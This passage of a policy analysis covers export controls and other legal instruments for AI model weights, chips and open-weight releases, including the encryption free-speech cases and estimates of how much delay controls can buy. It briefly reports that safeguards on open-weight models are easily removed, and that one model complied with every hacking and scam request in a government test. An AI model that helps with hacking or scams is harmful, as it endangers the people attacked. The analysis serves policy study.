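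Weights that an American developer installs in Singapore remain subject to the EAR. If a local partner copies them to a server in Jakarta, that is a reexport, and BIS can require a licence for it.

The EAR cover a foreign product with American content only if the American share is large enough. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the limit, called the de minimis level, at 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed ones, such as Iran. Only content that would itself need a licence for the destination counts toward the share. Suppose a Toronto company sells a program for $100,000, and $20,000 of that is an American component that needs a licence for both Iran and Vietnam. The share is 20%, so the EAR would cover a sale to Iran but not one to Vietnam.

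This calculation works better for a machine with priced parts than for a model. If the Toronto company trains American weights further on its own data, nearly every weight changes, and there is no obvious way to price the American share of the result. Under the guidelines, licence requirements based on a dangerous user or use also don't count. One of the two grounds in the June letter to Anthropic was such a requirement, and on that ground alone, Fable 5's weights would have counted as zero in a foreign product. Technology that a company used only to make its product doesn't count either, so a foreign model trained on an American model's answers probably has no American content for this purpose.

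The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers items with no American parts. A foreign-made item can come under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of that technology. For example, if a Taiwanese factory makes an AI chip on machines that depend on American technology, BIS can require a licence to send the chip from Taiwan to Malaysia, even though it never enters the United States.

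BIS used an early version of the rule against one company, Huawei. According to *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS extended the approach in 2022 to Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing. It also announced versions of the rule for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine.

The AI Diffusion Rule applied the same idea to models by treating the chips in a foreign data centre as the factory and the weights as the product. An Indian company that trained a powerful closed model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed American permission to send its own weights to Kenya. The rule also covered versions that the company trained further or compressed. The control has covered nothing since November 2026, when BIS removed the list entry for weights.

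### Controls that follow the person or the owner

The EAR also apply the deemed-export concept abroad. If a Canadian company releases controlled American source code to a Chinese employee in Toronto, the release is a deemed reexport to China. If the employee had already become a permanent resident of Canada, they count as Canadian, so the release is not a deemed reexport.

The limits on US persons also apply abroad, and the eCFR text sets a presumption of denial for anyone who seeks a licence to help Chinese military intelligence. Congress has given BIS wider power, covering Americans' work for foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed extending the limits to other military users and intelligence agencies, but the August 2026 text still covered only military intelligence among such bodies.

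For some work on chip-making, an engineer's employer matters more than their nationality. An American can do the work without a licence for a company based in the United States or a listed partner country, unless a Chinese company is the majority owner. The same person may need a licence to do the same work as a freelancer for a company based elsewhere.

BIS also tried to follow ownership more generally with its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which would extend restrictions on listed companies to any business at least 50% owned by them. BIS suspended the rule that November and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments, so a company's status under American law may depend on trade negotiations unrelated to its conduct.

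BIS can cut a foreign company off from its suppliers even if the company has no assets in the United States to seize. A denial order binds foreign persons as well as Americans, and the Entity List can require a licence for nearly anything American that the company wants to buy. This threat is serious for a data centre that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but much less so for a company that buys everything from Chinese suppliers, or for a hacker with a stolen account. Prosecutors can also charge an individual abroad, then wait for that person to visit a country that will extradite them.

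Companies with American operations are easier to punish. In 2023, Seagate, which had a large business in the United States to protect, agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made hard drives to Huawei without a licence.

### Rules that follow the market

The AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company and its servers are. Offering the model to customers in the EU through an API is enough, even if the service is free. The EU market is defined by users' location rather than their nationality, so it includes an American using the model in Paris.

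The act also applies to companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system if people use its output in the EU. For example, a recruitment firm in Montreal that uses AI to rank applicants for a client in Lyon can come under the act without having an office or a server in Europe.

A developer can stay outside the EU's AI Act by refusing to serve the EU, but the duties may then fall on another company. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company counts as the model's provider. It would then have to document and perhaps test a model that it did not train and may be unable to inspect.

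A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it before marketing a general-purpose model. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. However, any fine falls on the provider, and a court outside Europe may refuse to enforce it.

Fines under European privacy law, which also applies to some companies with no European office, can be hard to collect. France fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. A developer that earns billions of euros in Europe has more to lose, because the Commission can restrict its sales there.

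China's rules on generative AI also apply to services offered in China, wherever the provider is based, but regulators can enforce them against a foreign service more directly, by having it blocked on Chinese networks.

### Terms that follow consent

A usage policy binds only those who accepted it. If a Toronto company lets a supplier in Hanoi use its account, the developer has a claim against the Toronto company but usually has no contract claim against the supplier.

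The developer can close an account wherever the customer's assets are, but collecting money from a customer abroad is harder. A court in Hanoi may not enforce a Californian judgment. But more than 170 countries have joined a convention on enforcing arbitration awards, so a developer that expects disputes abroad may prefer an arbitration clause.

Contracts can also extend a government's rules to people it cannot easily reach. Developers' terms commonly require customers to obey American export law. If a Brazilian reseller ignores BIS rules, the developer can cut off its access to the model the same day, even if no American prosecutor ever charges it.

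### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 combines the links to the item and the owner. It requires a licence for advanced chips that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, whatever the nationality of its staff, if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

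The rule leaves a foreign data centre few ways around it:

- **Mixing chips with other equipment.** The de minimis exception does not apply, so a foreign-made server with controlled American chips inside is still covered.
- **Splitting the work.** According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold of roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips applies to the combined total of data centres that share their work as one system.
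- **Hiding the customer's owner.** BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
- **Relying on existing contracts.** A data centre that already supplied this much computing has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

BIS will review applications case by case. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and the four other countries where it fears diversion, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The commerce secretary can add countries to this list. American-owned companies are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipment.

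The rule on Chinese customers does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But a customer can use the same chips to train a language model, so a data centre may have to monitor what the customer runs as well as check who it is.

The limit works better against training a large model from scratch than against copying one. If each H200 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them perform about 3 × 10^17 a second and would take about a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A distillation run of 6 × 10^21 operations, like the small one described earlier, would take them under six hours.

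The rule also does not restrict the finished model. A Chinese company that stays below the limit could train a model on rented chips in Japan and take the weights home. BIS controls the chips instead, partly because few other countries can supply replacements.

BIS also threatens governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering their status in the American export control system. In the press release announcing the rule, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it (BIS, 2026). Their involvement may make the threat more credible, since import restrictions are outside BIS's usual work.

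### Why unmatched controls leak

Suppose the United States required a licence to offer an American model to companies in Vietnam, and a French developer sold a model that was nearly as good. A Vietnamese company could switch to the French model in an afternoon. The French developer would gain a customer, which would give France a reason not to copy the American rule. A customer that still wanted the American model might get it through a reseller in a country that does not check where its exported services go.

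For chips, the foreign direct product rule closes much of this gap because foreign manufacturers depend on American technology. A foreign model developer may also depend on American chips, but once it has them, it can usually sell its model without BIS's permission. The United States therefore needs other governments' cooperation more to control models than to control chips.

The main forum for that cooperation is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of arms and of goods with both civil and military uses. It can't impose controls. All members must agree before an item is listed, and each then decides how to apply the listing under its own law. Russia is a member and can block proposals aimed at it. China isn't a member, so even a unanimous decision would leave out the other main source of leading models.

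Agreed controls can also take years to take effect. Wassenaar added tools for intrusion software to its control list in 2013, but security researchers objected that the wording would restrict their ordinary work. The United States put its version into effect only in 2022, after negotiating exemptions. A control on a named AI model would probably be obsolete long before nine years had passed.

The EU's common regulation on dual-use goods, Regulation 2021/821, builds on the Wassenaar list. Its controls generally depend on where software or technology goes, not on the nationality of a person inside the EU who receives it. Showing listed source code to a Chinese engineer in Paris is not normally an export, but emailing it to the same engineer in Shanghai is.

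The regulation's catch-all clauses can cover items that are not on the list:

| Clause | When an unlisted item can need authorisation | How well it suits an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | For chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and their missiles, or a military end use in an arms-embargoed country | Covers a model built into a drone, but perhaps not one that helps an army's analysts read documents |
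| Article 5 | For cyber-surveillance that may serve repression or serious human rights abuses | Covers tools specially designed for covert surveillance, which a general model is not |
| Article 9 | When a member state imposes its own control for public security or human rights | The most flexible, but it starts with one country |

Article 4 defines military end use narrowly, mainly as putting an item into military equipment or using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment. Under Article 9, France could add model weights to its national list without waiting for the other 26 member states. Article 10 would then allow, but not require, those states to demand authorisation for exports of the same item from their territory.

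As of early December 2026, no American ally appears to have AI model weights on its export control list. Since 2024, several allies have introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and chip technology without waiting for Wassenaar. They could do the same for weights, but the United States no longer has a weights entry for them to match. China's draft catalogue would restrict more kinds of model transfer than any American or allied control list now in force.

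BIS can reward a country for matching its controls. It normally claims authority over certain foreign chip-making machines with any American content, but it exempts them if the exporting country controls them itself. Japan added such equipment to its own control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, so their companies then had one set of rules to follow for those machines instead of two. The United States could offer the same exemption for model weights, but few allies would gain much from it while their own companies can export models freely.

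### A Toronto company, a Paris office and a model in Singapore

A hypothetical software company in Toronto has 40 employees there and ten in Paris. One of the Toronto engineers is a Chinese citizen on a work permit. The staff use an American developer's model, which runs on servers in Singapore, and the company builds it into a product for European shipping firms.

| Instrument | Who has to act | What it requires in this case |
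|---|---|---|
| US control on weights | The developer | No licence to install them in Singapore, unless BIS sends a letter or the developer knows of a forbidden user or use |
| US control on chips | The chip exporter | A licence for new advanced chips sent to Singapore, or a report if an American company is receiving them |
| EU AI Act | The developer and the Toronto company | The developer must meet the duties for its model, and the company those for its product and its use in Paris |
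| EU dual-use regulation | The Toronto company | An authorisation to send listed software or technology out of Paris, though a general one covers most exports to Canada |
| Usage policy | The Toronto company | Keep to the permitted uses and countries, and pass the limits on to its own customers |

The Chinese engineer can use the model like everyone else. Whether the November rule applies depends on where the company has its headquarters, which is Canada. If a Chinese group bought the company, its computing would count towards the limit, though a business of this size would use far fewer than 760 chips. The developer would probably react first, because its terms may bar Chinese-owned customers of any size.

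Whether export controls apply depends more on what the engineer can see than on where the server is. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports* warns that giving a foreign person abroad access to controlled technology or source code may count as a release. A chat window doesn't reveal either, but an administrator's login to the server that holds the model's weights might reveal controlled technology if BIS controlled the weights again.

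Even then, the company might not have to exclude the engineer. An exception in the EAR covers regular employees in the country where their employer operates, provided that the employer may receive the technology. One way to qualify is to have the engineer sign a confidentiality agreement and to check for close contacts with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel or a second salary. Under the rule, nationality alone does not prohibit access.

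Travel can change what the contract allows. If the engineer visited family in Shanghai and logged in from there, the company could breach the developer's supported-country terms, even though the contract allowed the same prompt in Toronto the day before.

If BIS issued another order like the one in June, the whole company would lose access, including any American in the Paris office. The company might still owe its European customers a working product. Whether it had to compensate them would depend on whether its own contracts excused a failure caused by a foreign government.

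Two other duties could collide:

**Access by nationality.** BIS might restore the Toronto company's access on condition that no Chinese citizen used the model. Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits discrimination at work because of citizenship, with limited exceptions that do not obviously cover an American licence condition. Under the EAR, complying with another country's law does not excuse a violation. Bell Helicopter faced a similar conflict in Quebec under separate American rules on arms exports. It refused an internship to a Canadian citizen born in Haiti, and Quebec's human rights commission announced a settlement in 2008. The Toronto company would do better to ask BIS for a condition based on screening users' contacts rather than their citizenship, as in the existing exception for employees.

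**Inspection by a foreign regulator.** If the European Commission used its power to demand access to a model during an order like June's, the developer would need an American licence to comply, because the Commission's experts are foreign persons. If BIS refused the licence, the developer would have to either break the order or risk a European fine. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign measures, but it mainly concerns American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The developer could ask the Commission to wait while it applied to BIS, but neither authority would have to agree.

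## Dealing with models whose weights are published

In June 2026, the Commerce Department could stop all use of Fable 5 by writing to one company. Nobody could do the same to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform from 16 July, then published the weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte package, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Since then, anyone with enough storage has been able to keep a copy, and neither Moonshot nor a government can find and delete every copy.

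Once a model's weights are published, a government can no longer keep them private, but it can make the model harder to find, more expensive to run or riskier to misuse. American export law is poorly suited to preventing publication or limiting use afterwards, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not cover published information.

### The exclusion for published information

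Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Someone can do this by posting it on a public website, putting it in an open library, handing it out at a public conference or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it.

The section does not mention model weights, but they probably qualify. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for weights excluded any that were "published" in this sense. BIS would have had no reason to exclude them unless it thought that weights could be published.

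WilmerHale adds that the result depends on the licence. If a developer let anyone download a model but barred them from sharing it, the weights would probably still be subject to the EAR, however many people downloaded them. K3's licence is a closer case. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell K3 as a hosted service. K3 probably still counts as published, because the licence restricts that business but lets people copy the file freely.

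Weights stored in the United States are subject to the EAR until the developer publishes them, but older official guidance suggests that the developer does not need a licence to publish them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) includes an answer to a scientist who wanted to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The scientist did not need a licence, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". By that reasoning, a developer could lawfully post weights publicly even if BIS had forbidden it to send them to a customer in Dubai.

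BIS could close this gap by adding an exception for weights to the exclusion. The exclusion already has two exceptions, which keep controls on some published encryption software and on files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception is the better model for weights, because machines use both kinds of file and people rarely read them. As of August 2026, BIS had not added an exception for weights.

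Such an amendment would come too late for K3. An American company might then need a licence to send K3 to a customer in Toronto, even though the customer could download the same file from a Chinese website.

Subscribers to Fable 5 receive only its answers, so its weights remain unpublished. The reference to subscriptions therefore doesn't support the defence that Harvard Law Review suggested for Anthropic, even though it might seem to cover a hosted model that anyone can pay to use.

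### Where a rule could still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where a few companies handle something that everyone else needs. K3 is a hard test of this idea because its developer is foreign and its weights are already public.

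| Point of control | Who could act on K3 | What American export law can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Moonshot and the Chinese government | Very little, since BIS has no control on foreign weights |
| Hosting platform | Hugging Face and similar sites | Nothing, if K3 counts as published |
| Cloud provider | Companies that rent out chips or sell K3 as a service | Control the chips and any unpublished versions of K3 |
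| Chip | Chip makers, exporters and data centres | Require licences, mainly to slow the training of later models |
| User | Police, employers and government departments | Restrict help for certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence bodies |

Before release, one company holds the weights and can still decide not to publish them. A conduct rule could require the developer to test the model at this stage with its safeguards off. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily. Safeguards still affect what a casual user can do, even though a determined attacker would get past them. An August 2026 article in Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in a US government test, while comparable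 American models refused nearly all of them.

US officials could have tested the hosted version of K3 in the 11 days between its launch and the release of its weights, but they had no legal power to stop the release. BIS could perhaps claim that power by treating the weights as a product of American chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for some closed models. Moonshot would then have to choose between obeying a foreign government about its own model and losing access to American chips.

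The Chinese government has much more control over Moonshot. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. China's October draft catalogue would at least give officials notice of new open releases.

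A government could order a hosting site such as Hugging Face to remove a model or identify everyone who downloads it. Removal helps if it happens within minutes, but later removal mostly inconveniences people who would not look for a copy elsewhere. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week a copy was on a public file-sharing network. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that identity checks would destroy open access and that thieves and intermediaries could get around them.

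Cloud providers are a better place to control access to a model as large as K3, because few people own the hardware to run it. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 12 chips, and a practical setup would be two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, renting them costs $32 an hour. A criminal group can afford that, but it has to find a willing provider, which can check the group's identity and close its account. Authorities can't rely on cloud providers in this way to control a smaller open-weight model that runs on a single computer.

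Export law applies again when someone improves a published model and keeps the result private. If a company in Ohio trained K3 further to find software flaws, the new weights would be unpublished and in the United States, so they would be subject to the EAR. BIS could send the company a letter requiring a licence before it exported them.

Chip controls do little to stop people from running K3. Under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, a data centre could run 47 copies of K3 on 16 chips each for Chinese companies before reaching the limit of about 760 H200 chips. If someone in a country outside the rule's scope ran the model, their use would not count towards the limit.

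The same controls can make it harder to train K3's successors, which is closer to what the controls are for. Morrison Foerster describes the American chip controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy leading models. The August article in Just Security says that Chinese developers have evaded these controls by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad. Later models matter even to people who already have K3. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend on the next release.

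Export law restricts a few kinds of help that users might give, such as an American's support for Chinese military intelligence. Using K3 to break into a company's network would be a crime under ordinary law, wherever the model came from.

In K3's case, Khawam's general claim holds best for chips, which are scarce and within BIS's jurisdiction, and least well for hosting platforms, where copies of the weights are free.

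### The July 2026 debate over Chinese models

K3's release also led US officials to consider restricting Chinese models inside the United States. According to Uren, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* relayed a report that the administration was also worried about cybersecurity.

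Moonshot denied copying other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made Fable 5 an unlikely source for K3. Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3. The timing does not rule out that Moonshot copied earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

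One of the ideas under discussion was, in Just Security's description, to impose "export controls on imports". In other words, the government wanted to limit what Americans could receive from China and use at home. The main proposals relied on several different powers:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of American items to Moonshot | Americans could still download K3 |
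| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with Moonshot or in its models | Congress exempted "informational materials", including imports |
| Commerce's rules on foreign adversaries' technology | Transactions that threaten national security | A free download may not be a transaction |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | American cloud providers | Customers could run the model themselves or use a foreign host |
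| Ban on government use | Public agencies and perhaps their contractors | Private users would be unaffected |

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit a plain download, Interconnected reports. Moonshot may have made the government's task easier by trying to earn money from K3, its open model. Nearly every cloud provider that sells access to models exceeds the $20 million revenue limit in K3's licence, so it has to make a contract with Moonshot. A contract with a Chinese company is clearly a transaction, and the government could forbid it under sanctions or Commerce's rules on foreign technology.

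A ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to a version that an American start-up had improved and someone later hosted in Europe. If all such versions counted as Chinese, the start-up could lose its product because an earlier developer was based in China. But any importer could avoid the ban with a few hours' work if a little further training made the model American.

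An industry letter against restrictions was first signed by 179 AI companies, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but supported safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and measures against Chinese companies that copy American ones.

Opponents of a ban also had a recent example of a Chinese model helping an American company. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion, and because the company ran the model on its own machines, it did not have to send its data to the developer. This weakens the concern about data reaching Beijing, but it does not address the concern about hacking, because an attacker can also run the model without the developer seeing how it is used.

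An article in Just Security proposes allowing models from any country onto the American market if they pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Such testing is feasible for Chinese open-weight models, since the government's standards institute has already made a preliminary assessment of one, K3. Enforcement would still fall mainly on companies that sell access, because a failed test would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The same article says that complaints about copying should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude goods that infringe intellectual property.

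The government did not impose a general ban. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over copying.

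Congress has been equally cautious. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI models from China and exports to it, including open models. According to Sharma, every restriction that Congress has enacted works through government purchasing instead. Such restrictions don't settle whether the government may forbid people to download a model. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

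### The encryption cases of the 1990s

The closest precedent for a control on publishing weights is the American control on exporting encryption software. Until 1996, the State Department licensed exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. The Commerce Department then took over and continued to require licences. Intelligence agencies feared that foreign targets would use the software to hide their communications.

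The government let authors send printed books of encryption code abroad without a licence, but required one to export the same code on a disk or post it online. A foreign reader could type or scan the printed code into a computer, so the control mainly slowed people down.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code, or a paper describing the program, without a licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the judges based their ruling on the fact that cryptographers use source code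 to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges did not say whether object code, the version a computer runs, was also speech.

The judges also objected to the licensing procedure. The rules set no clear limits on when officials could refuse a license, and an applicant could not ask a court to review the decision. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, but the president had no deadline.

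*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the larger panel never ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export control was constitutional. It sent the case back to a lower court because the government had changed its rules in the meantime.

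The new rules of January 2000 let people post encryption source code online without a licence if they told the government where to find it. In October, a further rule (Federal Register, 2000) extended this to object code made from that source code, if the object code was also free. The lawsuits were one reason for the change. American software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and strong encryption was already available abroad.

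A notice requirement would suit weights better than a licence if the government mainly wanted time to prepare. If a developer had to give notice 30 days before publishing a model that could find software flaws, officials could warn hospitals and power companies to update their systems. But under the encryption rules, a notice could arrive at the same time as the code, which would be too late.

The comparison with encryption has limits. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that is good at hacking can harm people who never chose to use it. People could also read the disputed encryption code, but they would learn almost nothing from reading K3's weights, which would fill about a billion pages at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

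### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that publishing weights is generally not protected speech, because people write source code partly for other people to read, while weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. He also argues that an object does not become speech merely because someone can learn from it. His example, borrowed from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, is a padlock, which is not speech even though taking it apart may be the best way to learn how it works.

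Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar argument based on the government's purpose. A law that restricts weights because they give people dangerous abilities is aimed at what the weights do. Courts have upheld restrictions of this kind even on source code.

One objection to this view, made in another Lawfare article, is that there is a strong case for treating language models as "pure speech" because their developers build them from human expression. Another is that researchers study weights to learn how models work, which they can't do if a developer publishes only a description. Rozenshtein accepts that some restrictions could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as banning a video game could violate players' rights even if nobody reads the game's object code. By that reasoning, a control on K3 would be harder to defend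 if it left Americans with no comparable model to use.

The Third Circuit decided the most recent major case on computer code, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, in February 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give files for 3D-printed guns to people without a manufacturer's licence. The court said that code can be protected speech, but that the company challenging the law had not provided enough facts to show its own files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, as Josh C reports in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

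If other courts follow this approach, a developer would have to show what its weights express and to whom. A research group that published a small model with notes on how particular weights behave would have a better claim than a company that posted only a large file for others to run. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech.

When a model is foreign, the rights at stake may be those of the American who downloads it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 2025, however, the court upheld a law requiring the video app TikTok to leave Chinese ownership or stop operating in the United States, mainly because of the data TikTok collected about Americans. That reason would be much weaker for K3, because someone who runs the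 model on their own computer doesn't have to send Moonshot any data.

### What a licensing scheme would need

A rule requiring official permission to publish may be a prior restraint. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because they let an official block publication before any judge has found the material harmful. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still treats a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint.

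Because it is unclear whether weights are speech, Vagle (2026) proposes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections from the start. These protections would add some delay and work, but the law should then survive whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. Without them, a ruling that weights are speech could cause the government to lose the whole licensing system just when it needed it.

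The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films. Together with later cases, it suggests three requirements for a law on weights:

- **Clear standards.** The law has to say which abilities justify a refusal, so that officials cannot block a model because they dislike its developer.
- **A short deadline.** The agency has to approve the release or go to court within a fixed time. If it does neither, the developer can publish.
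- **Prompt court review.** A judge has to decide quickly, and the government has to prove its case.

BIS's ordinary process would have trouble meeting these requirements, because it can take more than 90 days and allows little court review. "National security" is also too broad a standard for developers to know which models they may publish.

A law that treated weights purely as functional objects might need fewer protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require a city to go to court before refusing a permit for a park event, because the permit rules did not depend on what people said there. The Court still expected adequate standards and a chance for judicial review. A government could make the same argument about weights if it tested only whether a model could break into computers, but the argument would fail if officials also considered the model's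 political answers.

Suppose a developer had to give a testing agency its model's weights 30 days before publishing them. The agency would remove the safeguards and test the model's hacking ability against a published pass mark, while keeping the exact tasks secret. By day 30, it would have to approve the release or ask a judge to block it, and the judge would have another 30 days to rule. The process would delay a harmless model by a month at most and a disputed one by up to two months. Two months is a serious delay for a company whose competitor published a model's weights 11 days after launching it.

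The argument for accepting that delay is that a government can lift a mistaken ban but cannot undo a mistaken release. But every publication is hard to reverse, so the government would still have to show that this particular release was dangerous. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War even though publication could not be undone.

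Judges have occasionally accepted such a restraint. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against an American developer could become pointless in the same way if a foreign company released an equally capable model while the judge was still considering the evidence.

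## Judging what a restriction achieves and what it costs

Even a lawful, well-drafted restriction can achieve nothing if its targets can get the same ability elsewhere. To judge a restriction, a government needs to compare, month by month, what the targets could do with and without it, then weigh the difference against the burden on everyone else.

Suppose a government blocks a foreign criminal group from using a new model that is good at finding software flaws. The group can still use an older model, a free one from another country or its own skills. The restriction therefore denies the group only the new model's advantage over the best of these alternatives. That advantage shrinks as free models improve, and disappears when one of them matches the new model.

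It is easier to compare what a restriction achieves with what it costs if officials write down beforehand whom they want to delay, which ability they want to deny them, when they expect an equally good free model to be available, and what defenders should do before then. The Commerce Department published none of this in June 2026, so outsiders have to reconstruct it.

### How much time a control can buy

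A simple subtraction gives the longest delay a control can cause:

longest delay = time from release until an equally capable model is freely available − time the target already had access

The first quantity depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared publicly available models on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the October figure from the research group Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months in July, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

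The June order came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For a control with that timing, the estimates give these limits:

| Basis | Ability | Release to free equivalent | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days | 90 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | About 119 to 210 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | About 180 to 210 days |
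| What happened after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both | 148 days | 145 days |

The last row ends on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and the first closed model to reach that score was Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

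These figures are upper limits, because the target may not have to wait for a free model. If a spy stole the weights 40 days after release, the control would have delayed the spy's employer by 37 days. A rival that used distillation to train a good enough copy by day 75 would have lost 72 days, and if it published the copy, everyone else's wait would have ended too. A criminal who got a false account through an American reseller a week after the control began would have lost a week.

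Even a modest chance that the target will get around a control considerably reduces the expected delay. Suppose a control could last six months, and at the end of each month the target has a one-in-five chance of getting around it. The expected delay is then about 3.7 months.

False accounts could not have given anyone access during most of the June order, because Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone. The shutdown made the order harder to evade, but it also cut off every legitimate user.

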